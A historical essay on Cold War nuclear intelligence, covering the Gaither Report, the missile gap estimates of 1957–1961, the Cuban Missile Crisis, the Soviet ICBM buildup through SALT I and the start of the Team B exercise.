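The panel's best advice fits the argument in Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which *Foreign Affairs* brought to a wide audience in 1959. Radar warning, dispersal and a ready bomber force all reduced what a Soviet surprise attack could achieve, and none required more bombers. Keeping bombers on alert left less time to check a warning, but commanders could still recall them.

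The missile recommendations are harder to defend on these grounds. The panel wanted most ICBMs in hardened bases and praised Polaris for its safety from attack, and both would have helped American forces survive. But it also wanted to quadruple the number of intermediate-range missiles and base them overseas, despite the risk of accidental war that worried Wohlstetter. The panel knew that Soviet bombers were as vulnerable to surprise attack as American ones, but it treated this as a chance to "negotiate from strength". Several hundred new American missiles would have given Soviet planners good reason to fear for their own forces.

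The foreword to the 1976 edition took the harsher view that the enlarged nuclear arsenal had produced "a dynamic arms competition" instead of stability. It compared the fear of falling behind to a ratchet that drove both sides to higher levels of weaponry. This plausibly describes the next two decades, but the foreword offered no evidence that the report caused the competition. Eisenhower approved far fewer missiles than the panel wanted, and Kennedy's larger programme had other causes as well. The foreword also understated what happened under Eisenhower by crediting the report with little immediate effect beyond slightly higher spending. The bomber alert expanded quickly during his presidency, although SAC had developed the idea before the panel endorsed it.

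The foreword was only partly fair in accusing the panel of entirely neglecting the possibility of arms control agreements in its plans for missile defence. The panel ended its timetable by stressing the importance of a dependable agreement to limit armaments. But it attached no proposal or budget to that statement, and none of the items the council sent to the departments for comment concerned an agreement. The report expressed fear of a shared catastrophe, but its only detailed plans were for strengthening one side.

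Senator William Proxmire, vice chairman of the Joint Committee on Defense Production, sent the 1976 edition of the Gaither Report to his colleagues on 9 April. The committee was reviewing civil defence, and officials were again warning of future Soviet superiority and asking for better strategic forces and costly shelters. The foreword used the 1957 report to challenge them. The report's charts of Soviet military effort overtaking American effort looked much like the Pentagon's new ones, and the missile gap had never appeared. The panel had called for urgent work on air and missile defences, yet later administrations had cut air defence to a small fraction of its former size, and the only American missile-defence site was closing that year. These failures justified demanding better evidence for the new forecasts but did not prove them wrong. The Soviet Union had only begun testing ICBMs in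 November 1957, but by 1976 it had well over a thousand.

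## The missile gap, 1957–1961

The missile gap was the belief, common in the United States from late 1957 until 1961, that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. American planners worried most about 1961, which fell within the Gaither panel's "very critical period". In mid-1961, the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers.

### The estimates

The first of these forecasts, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), came two months after Sputnik. In it, the intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have up to 10 prototype ICBMs sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. It could have 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first 10. In November 1958, a committee of missile specialists reviewed the evidence in the United States Intelligence Board's *Status of the Soviet ICBM Development Program* (1958) and moved the dates back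 to late 1959 for the first 10, late 1960 for 100, and late 1961 or 1962 for 500.

From 1960, the estimates counted missiles on launchers, a better measure of how many could be fired at once. The last row of the table comes from *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history of the episode by Parkinson and Potter.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
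| December 1957 | 500 possible between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | no figure |
| November 1958 | over 100, rising to 500 in late 1961 or 1962 | no figure |
| February 1960 (NIE 11-8-59) | 140–200 | 350–450; Air Force 640 |
| August 1960 (NIE 11-8-60) | CIA 150; Army and Navy 50; Air Force 200 | CIA 400; Army and Navy 200; Air Force 700 |
| June 1961 (NIE 11-8-61) | 50–100; Army and Navy "a few"; Air Force at least 120 | 150–300; Army and Navy 100–200; Air Force 550 |
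| September 1961 (NIE 11-8/1-61) | 10–25 in September; Air Force about 50 | 75–125; Air Force about 250 |
| Later count of launchers | 4 | 91 |

The CIA's August 1960 figure for mid-1961 comes from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), which the agency wrote in May 1961, when it was already preparing to cut the number.

The agencies had chosen the figures 10, 100 and 500 arbitrarily, and said so in both early papers. They wanted to find out whether Soviet industry could produce a force of 500, and had no evidence that Moscow planned one. The journalist Fred Kaplan, speaking at the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library and Museum's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, pointed out that 500 was also the number of bombers in the previous alarm.

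### From test flights to a missile force

In December 1957 the analysts knew of only four launches from Tyuratam, the Soviet test range in Kazakhstan, and two of those had put satellites into orbit. They worked out the rest in steps:

1. The Soviet Union would want a missile that worked at least half the time, with a CEP of five nautical miles or less (half the warheads would fall within that distance of the target). Getting there would take 20 to 50 test flights.
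2. At three or four flights a month, the first ten missiles could be ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959.
3. Factories could then go from six or seven missiles a month to about 40 within 10 to 14 months.
4. To put 500 missiles in the field, they would have to build more than 700, because crews would use some for tests and training.
5. Basing the 500 on special trains or at fixed sites would cost the equivalent of $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion, which the Soviet economy could afford.

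Each step in the analysts' reasoning was about what the Soviet Union could do. They admitted that they did not know which factories were building ICBMs and had no direct evidence of launch sites outside the test range.

The first step soon came into doubt, because the Soviet Union tested only five ICBMs in the first ten months of 1958, and one of those tests probably failed. The committee that reviewed the evidence that November decided that the agencies had been wrong to expect frequent tests, and that the Soviet Union was testing about as often as it had planned. It warned that the pace would have to increase for the forecast of 500 to come true, but left that number almost unchanged. The committee also had no good evidence on whether Moscow put missiles ahead of space flight. It assumed that missiles came first, partly because they were the more serious threat to the United States, but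 that was weak evidence of Soviet priorities.

The same thing happened a year later. A panel of outside experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft had expected 20 to 30 more tests by July 1959, but by late August there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, but still thought the Soviet Union might have 400 to 500 missiles in service by late 1962.

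For the February 1960 estimate, analysts also considered how many missiles a Soviet planner might want. According to the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, they calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would very probably do severe damage to the American bomber bases. But bombers in the air, submarines and aircraft carriers could still retaliate, and only a crash programme could produce that many missiles in time. Most of the agencies saw no sign of such a programme and settled on an estimate of 140 to 200 missiles. The low end matched the output of one factory and the high end that of two.

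The Air Force's intelligence chief gave a similar figure for 1961 but expected much higher ones for later years, including 880 missiles on launchers by mid-1964. He believed that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would not be satisfied with deterring an attack. He also thought their missiles were more accurate and reliable than the other agencies did, so that fewer would be needed to threaten the bomber bases. Photographs of a test range could not settle the disagreement, which was largely about what Soviet leaders wanted.

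### Why Khrushchev's boasts were believable

On 5 February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". He also boasted of turning out missiles like sausages. In June two CIA analysts who had studied Soviet statements about rockets accepted the claim of mass production as fact.

U.S. intelligence agencies had some reason to believe Soviet claims about missiles. In their December 1957 estimate, they observed that such announcements generally rested on a real achievement or an assured capability, and the ICBM test announced that August had been real. The Soviet Union had also fired at least 300 shorter-range ballistic missiles since 1953, with few failures in flight. It was deploying medium-range missiles in large numbers, and by 1961 it had an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for them, mostly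 within reach of Western Europe. A country with this missile record that had also put satellites into orbit could plausibly mass-produce ICBMs.

Khrushchev's foreign policy made the claim more convincing. In late 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to agree to a German peace treaty on his terms, which threatened their position in Berlin. The historian Timothy Naftali told an audience at the Kennedy Library that the Soviet Union did not act as if it were behind, and that an American president could hardly dismiss its claims as a bluff without very good intelligence. Memories of Hitler also encouraged people to assume that a tyrant who made threats must feel strong.

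Naftali, who has worked with Soviet records, thinks Khrushchev bluffed because he felt weak. Khrushchev feared that the United States would take advantage of its lead, and after visiting America in 1959 he decided to spend less on conventional forces and to wait for better missiles. He meant his boasts to protect the Soviet Union in the meantime. Instead, they strengthened the American case for building more missiles, which left the Soviet Union further behind.

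### Looking for missiles that were not there

In its November 1958 review, the committee found no evidence that the Soviet Union had any ICBMs ready for use. But it added that even if the Soviet Union had started building a force of 500, the activity so far would probably be too small for American intelligence to detect. If so, the failure to find any missiles was only weak evidence against the forecast. The analysts had good information on flight tests because they could track missiles in the air, but they could not search the whole Soviet Union for launch sites.

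By 1960 this argument was weaker, because a force of 140 to 200 missiles due the next year would have needed extensive construction. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on Soviet missile production, used American experience to estimate that a 500-missile programme on the forecast schedule might employ up to half a million construction workers. It would also need many factories, and the trains, messages and supplies for all this should have left traces. Parkinson and Potter write that U-2 flights had missed large areas of the country, which could explain why no one had seen a launch site, but that analysts could not explain the absence of these other signs.

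In the spring of 1960, a working group checked about 95 suspected launch locations. Many came from a list that the Air Force had withheld until the other agencies demanded the evidence. The group confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam. It classed four sites as possible, could not decide about twelve, and judged the rest doubtful or ruled them out. Air Force officers argued that the search was missing the missiles. Kaplan recalled that even years later, some of them showed slides of a medieval tower in Siberia and suggested that it might hide an ICBM. The best reply was to ask where the tower's supplies and command post were, since a missile would be of little use without them.

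On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, including Plesetsk and Yur'ya in the north. Had the flight been completed, it might have shown that the Soviet Union was building sites for a new missile, which would have undermined the forecasts more than a year sooner. The shootdown ended U-2 flights over the country. The next estimate, that August, contained 36 dissenting footnotes, and its highest forecast for mid-1961 was four times its lowest. The Army and Navy gave low figures that were closest to the truth, but according to Kaplan, other officials discounted them because neither service stood to gain from a large Soviet missile force.

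Sherman Kent chaired the board that drafted the estimates. In a note of February 1961, which appears in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), he called the evidence on missile production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He wrote that the agencies would have given no numbers for a less important weapon, but the ICBM was too dangerous for them to refuse. John F. Kennedy had just won an election in which he had warned of a missile gap. It would have been more accurate for the agencies to say they did not know, but military planners needed a number to decide how many missiles to buy.

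### Corona, Penkovsky and the two estimates of 1961

The CIA's Corona satellites took photographs from orbit and dropped the film back to Earth. The first successful mission, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined, according to Bird and Bird. Corona's pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but in time the satellites could cover most of the places where a missile force might be.

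Colonel Oleg Penkovsky of Soviet military intelligence contacted the CIA and the British in the same month and first met their officers in April 1961. He told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force was practically non-existent. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because the Communist Party could direct the whole economy towards building them.

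The June 1961 estimate reduced the mid-1961 figure to between 50 and 100 launchers. The agencies still could not tell whether they had found so few sites because of Soviet secrecy or because there were few to find. The CIA (1961) explained in an annex that its bomber estimates started from good evidence on production and existing units, while its missile estimates relied much more on indirect evidence and on ideas about how Soviet planners thought.

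Photographs taken that June and July answered the question. According to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), analysts knew that the first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, needed massive launch pads served directly by rail. At Tyuratam they had also seen a pair of simpler pads, served by road, which they concluded were for a smaller missile still in testing. The new photographs showed three complexes under construction elsewhere in the country, all with the simpler pads. These complexes were therefore probably meant for the smaller missile, which would not be ready until the second half of 1962, and only a few sites could have the SS-6.

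The analysts now believed that around 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a small number of SS-6s and to concentrate on a replacement. The SS-6 was a good space rocket but a poor weapon, because it was huge and had the same fuel problem as other early ICBMs. Earlier forecasters had assumed that a missile that tested well would soon enter service in large numbers.

In September the agencies lowered their estimate to 10–25 launchers. They thought they had good coverage of just over half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, so the upper figure allowed for sites they had missed. They forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the later count was 91. This forecast was much better than the earlier ones because analysts based it on the sites they could see and the time needed to build them, about two years for the early complexes.

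Penkovsky's account fitted the photographs, but his word alone had not been enough to bring the June estimate down to the right level. The Air Force still dissented in September and put the Soviet force at about 50 launchers. It argued partly that an aggressive Soviet foreign policy "indicates a substantial ICBM capability", which was the inference Khrushchev's bluff depended on.

### Four missiles against forty

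Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked on nuclear strategy at RAND during the missile gap. In his memoir, he recalled learning in 1961 that the Soviet Union had "exactly four" ICBMs, all at Plesetsk, against about forty American ones. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay that draws lessons from the episode for competition over AI, quotes the passage and connects the figure with the June estimate.

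Neither estimate gives the figure of four that Ellsberg remembered. In June the main forecast was still 50 to 100 Soviet launchers, more than the forty American missiles. In September it was 10 to 25. The agencies had not confirmed any launchers at Plesetsk, and wrote that there might be "as few as two" or four or more. The naval intelligence chief doubted that Plesetsk was an ICBM site. The historian John Prados told a Kennedy Library audience that the number four never appeared in a National Intelligence Estimate. The later count shows that Ellsberg was right about the size of the Soviet force, but he remembered the estimate as more precise than it was. On the September figures, the American lead was between about 1.5 to 1 and 4 to 1, not 10 to 1.

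Ellsberg was most interested in what the lower missile numbers implied about Soviet intentions. He and his colleagues had assumed that Soviet leaders were seeking world conquest, as Hitler had, and would take any chance to disarm the United States. The Soviets' best chance came between 1959 and 1962, when American bombers were exposed and most of the hardened missile silos had not yet been built, but they did not take it. Ellsberg wrote that this "virtually demolished" the assumption, because a state bent on a first strike would have built the missiles when it could.

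The CIA had come close to making the factual part of this argument. *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*, a paper for the president by Charles Cabell, then the CIA's acting director, reported that Soviet leaders had "deliberately elected" to deploy a small force although they could have deployed considerably more. According to Naftali, the Russian material now available also shows that Soviet leaders were not seeking the ability to launch a first strike and were afraid of an American one.

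Ellsberg's inference is strong evidence against the idea that Soviet leaders were racing for a first-strike capability above all else, but weaker evidence about their aims in general. They may have held back for several years because the SS-6 was so awkward and they were waiting for a better missile, rather than because they had no wish to attack. In September the agencies still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers as soon as practicable. The medium-range missiles facing Europe also show that they were willing to build in quantity when they had a suitable design.

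### Why the United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles

The American ICBM programme predated the missile gap. The United States attempted an ICBM test in June 1957, two months before the first Soviet success. But alarm about the gap helped to justify a faster and larger programme, and the September 1961 estimate did not reverse the expansion. The programme's main weapon was the Minuteman, a solid-fuel missile based in silos.

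Air Force leaders wanted thousands of Minuteman missiles. The largest request, for 10,000, is usually credited to General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command. Gresham repeats the number in a confused sentence that describes the Minutemen as part of a future Soviet force, but he correctly notes that it was ten times what the United States built. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, settled on about 1,000.

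Kennedy asked McNamara why the country needed so many missiles when the Soviet Union had fewer than expected. According to Naftali, the answer was political. No one wanted to risk Moscow starting a major programme the next day and leaving the United States behind four years later. Kennedy had once said of uncertain evidence, "I want us to err on the side of security." On that view, it was better to waste money on extra missiles than to have too few, which might be fatal.

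This argument had some merit, because new missiles took years to build and the agencies thought that from about 1963 the Soviet Union could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year. But they also expected to detect the construction this would require. Since Soviet sites took roughly two years to build, satellites would give Washington some time to respond, which it had not had in 1957. The United States could have started with a smaller force and enlarged it if new Soviet sites appeared.

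Some of Kennedy's advisers argued for a smaller force. Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, and Carl Kaysen, who worked on the National Security Council staff, warned that a large American lead would push the Soviet Union to build more. They also worried about how the programme would look to Moscow. Silos protected the Minutemen, but the new Soviet complexes stood in the open, with pairs of launchers only three or four nautical miles apart, and the agencies considered them highly vulnerable. A thousand Minutemen were far more than the United States needed to survive an attack by about a hundred inaccurate Soviet missiles, and a Soviet planner could easily see them as preparation for a first strike.

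McNamara knew that the gap had been false. In a conversation that Kennedy secretly recorded, McNamara called it a "myth" created by emotional but patriotic people in the Pentagon, and Kennedy joked that he had helped spread it himself. By October 1961 the administration was saying publicly that the United States was ahead.

Kaplan thinks the American buildup may have spurred the Soviet Union to match it, though he acknowledges that others believe Moscow would have built as many missiles anyway. The intelligence agencies saw no sign in March 1963 that the Soviet Union was trying to equal the American total, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963). But they judged that Soviet leaders were "far from willing to accept a position of strategic inferiority" and would look for other ways to offset the American lead.

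## The Cuban Missile Crisis: arms agreements and a Soviet buildup, 1961–1972

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Within a year they had agreed on a direct communications link and a partial ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union also expanded its ICBM force, from about 200 missiles in 1964 to more than 1,200 by 1970. Fear from the crisis contributed to both the agreements and the buildup, though both had earlier origins.

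### The Gilpatric speech

On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, described American nuclear strength to businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia. He said the United States had 600 heavy bombers and, after a Soviet surprise attack, could still do at least as much damage as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. He contrasted Soviet threats of rocket attacks with "the hard facts of United States nuclear superiority". Time printed long excerpts from the speech.

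In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), Gilpatric recalled that Kennedy's national security adviser wrote parts of the speech and that Kennedy read it in advance. He said the administration wanted Khrushchev to know that it would resist any threat to Berlin, and wanted the NATO allies to strengthen their conventional forces. In an interview for the broadcaster GBH, he added that Washington did not want to look weak after the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in April 1961.

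According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Kahan and Long, 1972), the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, responded by accusing the United States of "preparing a surprise nuclear attack". Two American statements in 1962 made Soviet leaders more suspicious. Kennedy said that in some circumstances the United States must be ready to use nuclear weapons first, and McNamara announced a counterforce policy.

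Gilpatric had described a second-strike capability, but American forces that could match the Soviet Union's even after an attack could do far more by attacking first. An American familiar with the speech wrote in a letter, now at the National Library of Medicine, that it would have driven a Soviet intelligence officer "up the wall". He added that the United States had also given detailed briefings to NATO governments, including some it knew Soviet agents had penetrated.

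The Soviet fear had some basis. According to The American Prospect (1994), the American military had been preparing plans for a pre-emptive strike since 1957, and senior officials presented an assessment of them to Kennedy in July 1961. Some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently believed the American missile lead might be large enough for a successful first strike in late 1963. Military staffs plan for many wars that no president intends to start, but Soviet leaders had no reliable way to know whether this was one of them.

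### Why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba

Naftali said at the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library and Museum that the speech helped bring on the crisis. According to records of the Presidium, the Soviet leadership's inner council, Khrushchev told his colleagues that war was now possible and that the Americans were going to copy the Soviet tactic of using weapons to frighten the other side into concessions. He put pressure on the United States around the world instead of waiting quietly for better missiles, because he thought he had to scare the Americans to deter them. Naftali found it odd that nobody in Washington had suggested telling Khrushchev privately that his bluff had failed, since the Kennedy brothers had a back channel to him.

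A private message would have embarrassed Khrushchev less, but it would not have reassured the allies or the American public. Saying nothing was risky too. Roger Hilsman, then the State Department's intelligence chief, wrote that the administration expected Khrushchev to push the world close to war over Berlin if he thought Americans still believed in the missile gap.

Kahan and Long put more weight on the American missile programme than on the speech. Kennedy had tripled the rate at which the country built Polaris submarines and doubled its capacity to produce Minuteman missiles, and he kept to this plan after the gap disappeared. Khrushchev did not want to pay for a crash ICBM programme, but he already had reliable medium-range missiles, and from Cuba they could reach the United States. Michel Tatu, a French journalist who wrote about Kremlin politics, made a similar argument in the American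 Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Michel Tatu, 1986*. He thought Khrushchev wanted to change the balance because the Soviet leader knew that he had too few missiles and that the Americans were building 1,000 Minutemen.

Other motives also fit the evidence. Aleksandr Alekseev, the Soviet ambassador to Cuba, told GBH (1989) that the missiles were meant to prevent an American invasion, a reasonable fear after the Bay of Pigs. Khrushchev may also have wanted to counter the American missiles in Turkey and Italy, or to gain more leverage over Berlin. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, said in GBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he didn't think Washington ever really knew why. The Presidium records are good evidence that the exposure of his bluff made Khrushchev more aggressive in 1962, but weaker evidence about why he chose Cuba.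 The Minuteman programme would have worried him even without Gilpatric's speech.

### The balance in October 1962

The United States had a large lead in nuclear weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente* (2013) gives 5,100 deliverable American weapons against 300 Soviet ones, or 17 to 1. The Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis* counts about 3,500 American nuclear weapons at the peak of the crisis, which would make the ratio about 12 to 1 if the figure of 300 Soviet weapons is right.

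The Soviet Union planned to have about 70 missiles in Cuba. Kahan and Long write that these doubled the number of warheads it could deliver to the United States by ballistic missile. The missiles could also reach American bomber bases without passing through the main warning system. But they stood in the open, so in a tense moment their crews would have had a strong reason to fire before American aircraft destroyed them. Schelling had described this mutual fear of surprise attack.

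Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba on 22 October and demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles. On 27 October his brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador that the United States needed a commitment by the next day or would remove the missiles itself. The president offered a pledge not to invade Cuba, and Robert Kennedy said that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey once the crisis was over. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles from Cuba on 28 October.

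The American lead did not make nuclear war acceptable to Kennedy. According to Kahan and Long, a Soviet first strike could have killed tens of millions of Americans, and an American first strike might have missed some Soviet weapons. Washington did not know that 158 Soviet nuclear warheads were already in Cuba, nearly 100 of them for short-range missiles. The American military had recommended an invasion, and the Federation of American Scientists thinks this would most likely have led Soviet troops to use some of the warheads. McNamara remembered leaving the White House that Saturday and thinking he might never see another sunset.

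It is harder to say how much the American nuclear lead helped make Khrushchev back down. Kahan and Long think it made him more cautious, but the United States also had overwhelming conventional forces near Cuba and could have destroyed the missile sites without nuclear weapons. They conclude that it is almost impossible to separate the effects of nuclear and conventional superiority. Soviet leaders still had reason to believe that they had lost because of their nuclear weakness.

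### The agreements of 1963

Kennedy gave the clearest statement of the fear of a shared catastrophe in his speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963. He told the graduating class that "the two strongest powers are the two in the most danger of devastation", and that a war would destroy everything they had built within 24 hours. He described a cycle in which suspicion on one side caused suspicion on the other and new weapons led to counter-weapons, and concluded from this that both countries had an interest in halting the arms race. Americans could accept his argument without trusting the Soviet Union, as long as they believed it would keep agreements that served its own interests.

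Ten days later the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. During the crisis, important messages had taken hours to arrive. On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Kahan and Long credit the crisis with giving both leaders a better understanding of the danger and making rapid progress on the test ban possible. Negotiations for a ban had begun in 1958, and the crisis revived them. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout, but it allowed both sides to keep testing underground and did not limit how many weapons they could build.

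Kahan and Long believe that Khrushchev wanted better relations both to reduce the risk of war and to slow American programmes while the Soviet Union built more missiles. The joint limits that followed from a shared danger were also useful to him in competing with the United States. In Washington, Paul Nitze, by then an assistant secretary of defense, came out of the crisis more convinced of the need for military strength.

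### "Remember Cuba?"

Many histories of the Soviet buildup quote a warning by Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister. In the usual version, he told the American negotiator John McCloy soon after the crisis that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. William Kaufmann, a Pentagon adviser, repeated a similar story to an interviewer for the National Security Archive, in which a Russian gave the warning to the American ambassador. But Kaufmann had forgotten who the Russian was and said, "I can't vouch for it."

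Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected to the United States, is a more useful source than the McCloy story because he describes how officials used the crisis in arguments about spending. In his memoir, excerpted in Time as *Breaking with Moscow*, he recalled the usually calm Kuznetsov saying with emotion that the Soviet Union would "never tolerate such humiliation" again. In this account, Kuznetsov was speaking to other Soviet officials, not threatening an American. Shevchenko also wrote that whenever anyone objected to the missile buildup in later years, someone was sure to ask, "Remember Cuba?" However, he was writing many years later, as a defector.

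The table shows how the Soviet ICBM force grew. The figures for 1964 to 1967, except for the forecast, come from Kahan and Long. The last two figures, which leave out some older missiles, come from Soviet archival papers that Podvig used in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008).

| Date | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| October 1963 | 105–120 launchers in service, by American estimate |
| Mid-1964 | 205–235 launchers, forecast in October 1963 |
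| Late 1964 | about 200 |
| 1966 | 340 |
| 1967 | 730 |
| 1970 | 1,254 |
| 1972 | 1,293 |

Nearly four-fifths of the missiles in 1970 were UR-100s, which Western governments called the SS-11. Kahan and Long described the new missiles as "hardened", but Podvig found that the silos of the 1960s were extremely vulnerable. The Soviet Union had caught up in numbers, but its land-based missiles could not be relied on to survive an attack, so in Podvig's view it had in effect limited itself to striking first.

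### Whether the crisis caused the buildup

The Soviet armed forces had wanted more missiles before the crisis. According to Shevchenko, military leaders disliked the plan to put missiles in Cuba because they wanted a long programme to reach parity with the United States and later overtake it, not "quick fixes". Khrushchev resisted because he wanted to spend more on consumers. Shevchenko writes that the crisis settled this dispute in the military's favour and that Khrushchev "had to forget butter".

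American intelligence from the following year does not show such a sudden change. The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8–63*, from October 1963, lists 18 Soviet ICBM complexes that American agencies had identified, all begun before December 1961. Deployment had paused in the summer and autumn of 1962, apparently because of technical problems with two missiles. The agencies believed Soviet planners had made important new decisions that year, but the reappraisal seems to have started before the crisis. They also thought Khrushchev was arguing more strongly for civilian spending.

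Kahan and Long's chronology fits this evidence better. After the crisis, Khrushchev deployed an existing missile, the SS-7, more quickly and continued developing its successors, but he refused to pay for a massive force. His colleagues removed him in October 1964, partly because of his reluctance to spend more on the military and his failure in Cuba. Early in 1965 the new leaders, Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, decided to deploy the SS-9 and SS-11 in large numbers and to build missile submarines like the American Polaris boats.

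The crisis therefore probably helped the buildup by weakening Khrushchev, who had been holding down military spending, and by giving advocates of more missiles an example that was hard to argue against. But the Soviet Union already had the designs, the military's support and a strong reason to build, since the Americans were heading toward 1,000 Minuteman missiles. A large Soviet buildup seems likely even without the crisis, though it might have come later or stopped at a lower number.

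### American estimates that were too low

After overestimating Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s, the American agencies underestimated the Soviet missile buildup of the 1960s. In October 1963 they forecast 400 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1969, but the Soviet Union passed 700 in 1967. According to Kahan and Long, the force it built between 1966 and 1969 was substantially larger than even the "worst case" American estimates.

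The agencies' short-term forecasts were much more accurate. Their forecast for mid-1964 was close to the later count because analysts could see most of those launchers under construction, whereas a forecast for 1969 depended on decisions that Soviet leaders had not yet made. The agencies still saw no sign that Moscow wanted to match the American total, and they expected the cost of missile defences, space flight and civilian programmes to limit its buildup. This was a reasonable reading of Khrushchev's policy, but he lost power a year later.

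As in the 1950s, analysts had based their estimates of the number of Soviet weapons on a judgment about Soviet intentions. This time they assumed too much restraint, and critics of the CIA used the mistake against the agency in the 1970s.

### The agreements of 1972

In 1965, while the Soviet buildup was still under way, the United States decided to buy the Minuteman III and the submarine-launched Poseidon, both of which would carry MIRVs. American planners mainly wanted to be sure that their warheads could get through Soviet anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences. The Soviet Union was building an ABM system around Moscow, and in 1967 the United States announced a limited one of its own, officially to defend against China.

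Kaufmann explained why defending a city could make it less safe. He recalled that about 40 warheads were enough to devastate Moscow. To overcome the city's defences, American planners added about 60 more, assuming that each interceptor would destroy one. If the interceptors performed worse, perhaps 80 warheads would get through, twice as many as before. Soviet planners also worried that accurate American MIRVs might destroy most of their missiles in a first strike and that American ABMs might stop many of the rest.

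By the late 1960s, the cost and danger of this competition had given Washington a reason to propose limits. Kahan and Long write that Moscow refused to negotiate until it had reached parity, including in the number of missiles. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, and the two governments signed the SALT I agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defended areas with up to 100 interceptors at each. A separate interim agreement froze ICBM and submarine missile launchers at the number already in service or under construction.

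Some people defend the Soviet buildup on the grounds that it led to these agreements, and the timing supports them. Soviet leaders were unlikely to accept a freeze that left them with 200 ICBMs against 1,000 Minutemen. But Kahan and Long argue that the two sides had already lost many chances for effective arms control by the time the talks began. The interim agreement did not limit bombers, medium-range missiles or MIRVs, so both countries could add thousands of warheads without building another launcher.

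## Team B and the dispute over Soviet aims, 1974–1978

In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside critics read its secret evidence on Soviet nuclear forces and write a rival to its yearly estimate. The critics became known as Team B, and the government's analysts as Team A. The teams mostly agreed on how many missiles the Soviet Union had but disagreed about why it wanted them. Team B's best-known panel concluded that Soviet leaders were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

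### The case for a second opinion

The Team B exercise grew out of the low missile forecasts of the 1960s. In his 1974 *Foreign Policy* article "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?", Wohlstetter compared the forecasts American defense secretaries had made since 1962 with the forces the Soviet Union later deployed. Most of the forecasts were too low, which undercut a common explanation of the arms race, that Americans kept exaggerating Soviet plans and then building weapons to match. Wohlstetter was right about the 1960s, but by starting in 1962 he left out the bomber gap and the missile gap, when Americans had overestimated Soviet forces.

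Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* shows that officials had been complaining about the estimates for years. In 1969 Melvin Laird, President Nixon's secretary of defense, wanted Congress to pay for a missile defence and told it that the Soviet SS-9 carried MIRVs or soon would. That year's estimate contradicted him. In 1973 the CIA's director, William Colby, abolished the office that had drafted the estimates and gave the work to individual officers, partly to make more room for dissent, but the critics were not satisfied.

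The most persistent critics of the intelligence estimates sat on the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders who reviewed intelligence work for the president. Its members included the physicist Edward Teller. In August 1975 the board asked President Gerald Ford to authorise a "competitive analysis" of Soviet forces. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, told Ford that the board was "overdoing the strategic estimate a bit" but that the estimates could be better, according to the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*. William Colby, the CIA director, persuaded Ford to wait for the 1975 estimate, and the board then found fault with that too.

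By the spring of 1976 Colby had left and Ford was fighting off a challenge from his party's hard-liners, which Pulcini thinks is why he gave way. The new CIA director, George H. W. Bush, had no objection. George Carver, one of Bush's senior officials, drafted a letter for the board to send Bush setting out the ground rules, and asked Bush's permission to pass the draft to the board. Bush wrote on Carver's note, "[L]et her fly!! OK". The board's chairman, Leo Cherne, signed the letter.

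### Three panels and a lawyer's brief

Team B consisted of three panels, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). One studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, another studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third studied Soviet strategic objectives. The CIA made the arrangements, but members of the advisory board took an active part in choosing the panelists.

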